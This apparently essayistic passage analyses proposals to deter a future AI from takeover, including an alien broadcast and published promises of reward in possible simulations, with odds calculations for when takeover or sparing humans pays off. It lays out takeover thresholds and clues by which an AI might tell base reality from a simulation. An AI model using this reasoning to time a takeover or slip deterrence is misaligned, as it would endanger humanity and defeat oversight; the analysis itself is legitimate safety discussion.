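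The proposal is aimed at our own AI as much as at the aliens. A commenter defending it said the broadcast has to be public so that it will restrain a future AI. Suppose an AI would get half as much under human control as from a successful takeover, and nothing from a failed one. It should attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If the warning were certain to reduce the value of a successful takeover by a tenth, this threshold would rise to about 56 per cent. But if the AI thinks the warning has only a one in 1,000 chance of having this effect, the threshold rises to 50.005 per cent, which would deter hardly any AIs.

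The rule about creators is more promising, because an AI may give up so little by sparing humans. If it has to give up one planet, and thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance of meeting aliens who follow the rule, sparing humans is worthwhile only if better treatment from those aliens is worth more than 1,000 planets. If sparing humans also delays its expansion by a year, which by Toby Ord's estimate puts 3 galaxies out of reach, better treatment has to be worth more than 3,000 galaxies, which only a very large civilisation could offer.

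Miller and Turchin would send the warning to distant targets first, such as the Andromeda galaxy, because they think nearby aliens probably know about us already. Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so the warning would arrive about 280,000 years before a ship travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light. Our AI would have to wait 5 million years for a reply before it could conclude that nobody was there. Miller and Turchin expect this uncertainty to make it more careful, though one commenter thought the signal might equally make it hurry.

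Others doubted that any aliens could use the warning. One argued that a civilisation as ignorant as ours will either destroy itself or grow wiser within a couple of centuries of inventing radio. If a galaxy produces one such civilisation every 10 billion years, the chance that Andromeda has one in a 200-year window when the message arrives is one in 50 million. Another argued that more advanced aliens would either have solved the problem or be AIs themselves. A third worried that aliens who hadn't thought of building an artificial mind would get the idea from us and overtake us. The reply to the first objection was that even a tiny chance of success may justify the broadcast, because it costs so little and could save so much.

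Nobody in the discussion calculated whether anyone in Andromeda could receive the signal. Before it collapsed in 2020, the Arecibo dish in Puerto Rico could send a beam as strong as the signal from a transmitter of about 20 trillion watts broadcasting in all directions. Even a very sensitive receiver in Andromeda would need a dish roughly 350 km across to pick up one bit a second from that beam. Aliens who could build such a dish are mostly the ones advanced enough to have the least need of the warning.

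### When somebody is simulating the recipients

A superintelligence that expects to meet the Andromedans might simulate their history. A warning from us about dangerous AI could change which AI they build, so an accurate simulation has to include it. The simulator can copy the message from its own receivers if the signal has reached them, or obtain it by simulating Earth too. A simulator that only samples typical civilisations doesn't need our particular message, and would give its inhabitants whatever signals such civilisations usually receive.

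This simulator is much less likely to overlook our message than a petition from inside the simulation, because it has to put our message there itself. If it got the message from its own receivers, it has already learned that a civilisation near the Sun was about to build an AI it might not control. That is more than it could learn about an actual neighbour by surveying hypothetical ones. The simulation can then show whether the recipients arm themselves, stop listening to the sky, delay their own AI or fail to understand the message. Miller and Turchin suggest writing in CosmicOS, an artificial language meant for anyone who knows physics and computing. A commenter asked whether anyone had tried it on physicists who had never seen it, and the person who answered knew of no such test, but a simulator of the Andromedans could try it on them.

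An attacker could also use a simulation to rehearse sending the aliens malicious code. The warning tells them to distrust Earth until they have verified who controls it, so the attacker has to pass that check. If one in a million candidate messages would fool them, an attacker with an accurate simulation could try 3 million and have a 95 per cent chance of finding one that works, then send it to the real Andromedans. Advice never to run code from anyone would be harder to exploit than advice to verify the sender, but it would also stop the aliens from accepting honest help.

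Earth's own AI has the most to gain from simulating the recipients, because it would otherwise have to wait 5 million years to learn how they reacted. But a simulation can show it only how such aliens would react if they existed, not whether they exist. Miller and Turchin rely on that uncertainty to restrain the AI.

Miller and Turchin also think the broadcast might help if we are the ones in a simulation. If the simulator has left out the other galaxies, only the simulator will receive the message. They suggest that simulators preserve branches with interesting developments, citing *Our Reality*. But *Our Reality* argues that the simulator runs more variants of a civilisation whose AI is hard to predict, which doesn't mean that it runs any of them for longer. They add that our AI might put off deciding how to treat us until it knows whether aliens received the warning, and so delay the outcome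 the simulator is waiting for. But they also predict that the simulation will end once humans lose control, so an AI that waited only after taking over wouldn't prolong it.

Miller and Turchin would normally advise humans not to listen to aliens, but they make an exception if we are about to build a paperclip maximiser. Suppose a message from friendly aliens would save us and one from hostile aliens would destroy us. If there is a 90 per cent chance that our own AI will destroy us anyway, listening gives us better odds as long as more than one in ten senders is friendly. In a simulation this calculation may be wrong, because the simulator chooses which messages we receive and there may be no friendly aliens sending them.

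### Promises to an AI that may be simulated

Matolcsi's post is a message to a being who may be simulated. He says he wrote it mainly to give a future AI evidence that somebody will reward it for sparing humans. The AI should infer that civilisations like ours contain people who want to make such offers, and that in some of those civilisations humans keep control and have the resources to make them. It shouldn't expect Matolcsi himself to run the simulation. He thinks such offers will be common even where humans keep control, because people there will also have been unsure beforehand whether they would.

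The post also addresses AIs that haven't taken over, because rewarding only those that take over and then behave well would make takeover more attractive. Matolcsi would give at least as good a reward to a capable AI that knowingly let humans change its goals. The reward would go to a revived copy of the AI, saved before the change.

Suppose an AI starts with a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that simulators who reward kindness exist. If they do, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. Suppose also that 90 per cent of civilisations produce a text like Matolcsi's in worlds with such simulators, compared with 60 per cent in worlds without them, and that the simulators copy these texts faithfully. When the AI finds the text, it can calculate:

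odds that rewarding simulators exist = 1/9 × 0.9/0.6 = 1/6

odds that it is simulated, if they exist = 2/1 × 0.9/0.9 = 2/1

The first line changes because such texts are more common in worlds where somebody will pay, while the second stays the same because the text is as common in the simulations as in base reality. The AI can therefore use the text as evidence about what kind of world it is in, but not about whether it is in a simulation or in base reality.

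This could still change its decision. The chance that rewarding simulators exist rises from 10 per cent to about 14, and the AI is in one of their simulations in two-thirds of those cases. Its chance of being in such a simulation therefore rises from 6.7 per cent to 9.5, just above the 1/11 (about 9.1 per cent) needed to make sparing the humans in return for 10 planets the better choice. An AI that used the self-indication assumption would pass that threshold without the text. It would give three times as much weight to worlds with rewarding simulators, because they contain three times as many AIs in its situation, and so would start with about a 17 per cent chance of being in such a simulation.

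### How much a promise is worth

The figure of 60 per cent may be too low, because frightened people can make promises even if no one like them will ever be able or willing to keep them. If 80 per cent of civilisations without rewarding simulators produced such texts, the AI's chance of being in a rewarding simulation would rise only to 7.4 per cent, and it would refuse the deal. More texts of the same kind would add little evidence, since the same fears produce them all.

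Matolcsi's promise also can't bind the people who would have to fulfil it, as the critic who compared it to a child's vow about comic books pointed out. Another commenter advised him to promise only to think carefully about the idea later. Matolcsi feared that he would then decide to keep the planets, and suggested promising to give them up if the tradeoff still looked roughly as it did in 2024 and no serious new drawbacks had appeared. This promise is more sensible, but the AI can rely on it less.

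The sacrifice may also seem larger to the people who would have to make it. One commenter argued that extra money matters less to rich people today partly because they use up the best opportunities to spend it on. People who spent resources directly on what they ultimately valued might not run out of opportunities, so a hundred-millionth of what they owned would matter more to them than the same fraction does to us.

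Some survivors might pay because their decision theory recommends it. But the critic who mentioned comic books said that his future self would then be following the theory because he thought it right, not because he had once promised to. For the AI, the promise is therefore only evidence of what kind of people humans are. Humans could give it better evidence by keeping promises that require them to give something up now. Matolcsi believes we should pay the AIs that work for us, and a civilisation that did so would be easier to believe than one that only published offers.

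### Reading the same words in two places

The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagined a similar message in 2004. Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the Moon when a letter arrives. Its senders write that they have made an exact duplicate of him in a copy of his base, that the duplicate is reading the same letter, and that they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Dr Evil knows that the senders never mislead anyone, so he believes that a duplicate exists, but he can't tell which of the two he is. Elga argues that he should think each equally likely.

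Elga limits this rule to people in the same possible world whose experiences are indistinguishable. It doesn't require anyone to think they are as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person, because those two cases belong to different possible worlds. An AI could use his rule for the second line of the calculation, but it needs evidence for the first. A promise from humans is weaker evidence than Dr Evil's letter, because humans sometimes mislead.

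Elga supports the rule with a thought experiment about a coin that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al, then wake only the original if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga thinks whoever wakes should still put the chance of heads at 10 per cent, because he has learned nothing about the coin. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) call this reasoning circular, because the answer of 10 per cent is right only for someone who already considers himself equally likely to be the original or the duplicate. Someone 90 per cent sure of being the original should think heads and tails equally likely.

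Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that such rules confuse uncertainty with risk. We know the odds when we roll a fair die, but someone who has no idea which of two people he is may have no grounds for assigning odds. If these critics are right, an AI needn't accept 2-to-1 odds that it is simulated just because there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. The message still wouldn't help it work out whether it is simulated, because it would find the same words either way.

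However, the text has to be equally common in simulations and in base reality. If the simulators left it out of half their runs, the odds in the second line would fall to 1 to 1, and finding it would be evidence of being in base reality. Turchin asks AIs to use the latest version of his *Message to Any Future AI* authorised by him or, after his death, by someone he doesn't name but thinks they could identify. A simulator could forge both the text and the authorisation.

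Other differences between simulations and base reality would give AIs a clue about which they are in. Matolcsi considers making the universe much smaller in some simulations, so that the AI suspects its simulators can offer it far more than it could ever conquer. But if half the simulations had small universes, an AI that saw a universe as large as ours would again have even odds of being in base reality.

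A published promise can itself give an AI a clue about whether it is simulated. Matolcsi says nobody should create a being that won't eventually be grateful to exist. An AI that was always miserable could conclude that nobody who followed this principle would have put it in a simulation, and that it could safely kill everyone. He accepts this danger because he considers the principle more important and such an AI unlikely.

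Matolcsi also has a clue about his own position that the AI lacks. He knows that he is conscious, and he would prefer to fill his simulations with actors or with humans who feel nothing. If only one in ten such simulations contained conscious humans, his odds of being in one would fall from 2:1 to 1:5. The AI can't check whether he is conscious, so its odds would stay at 2:1.
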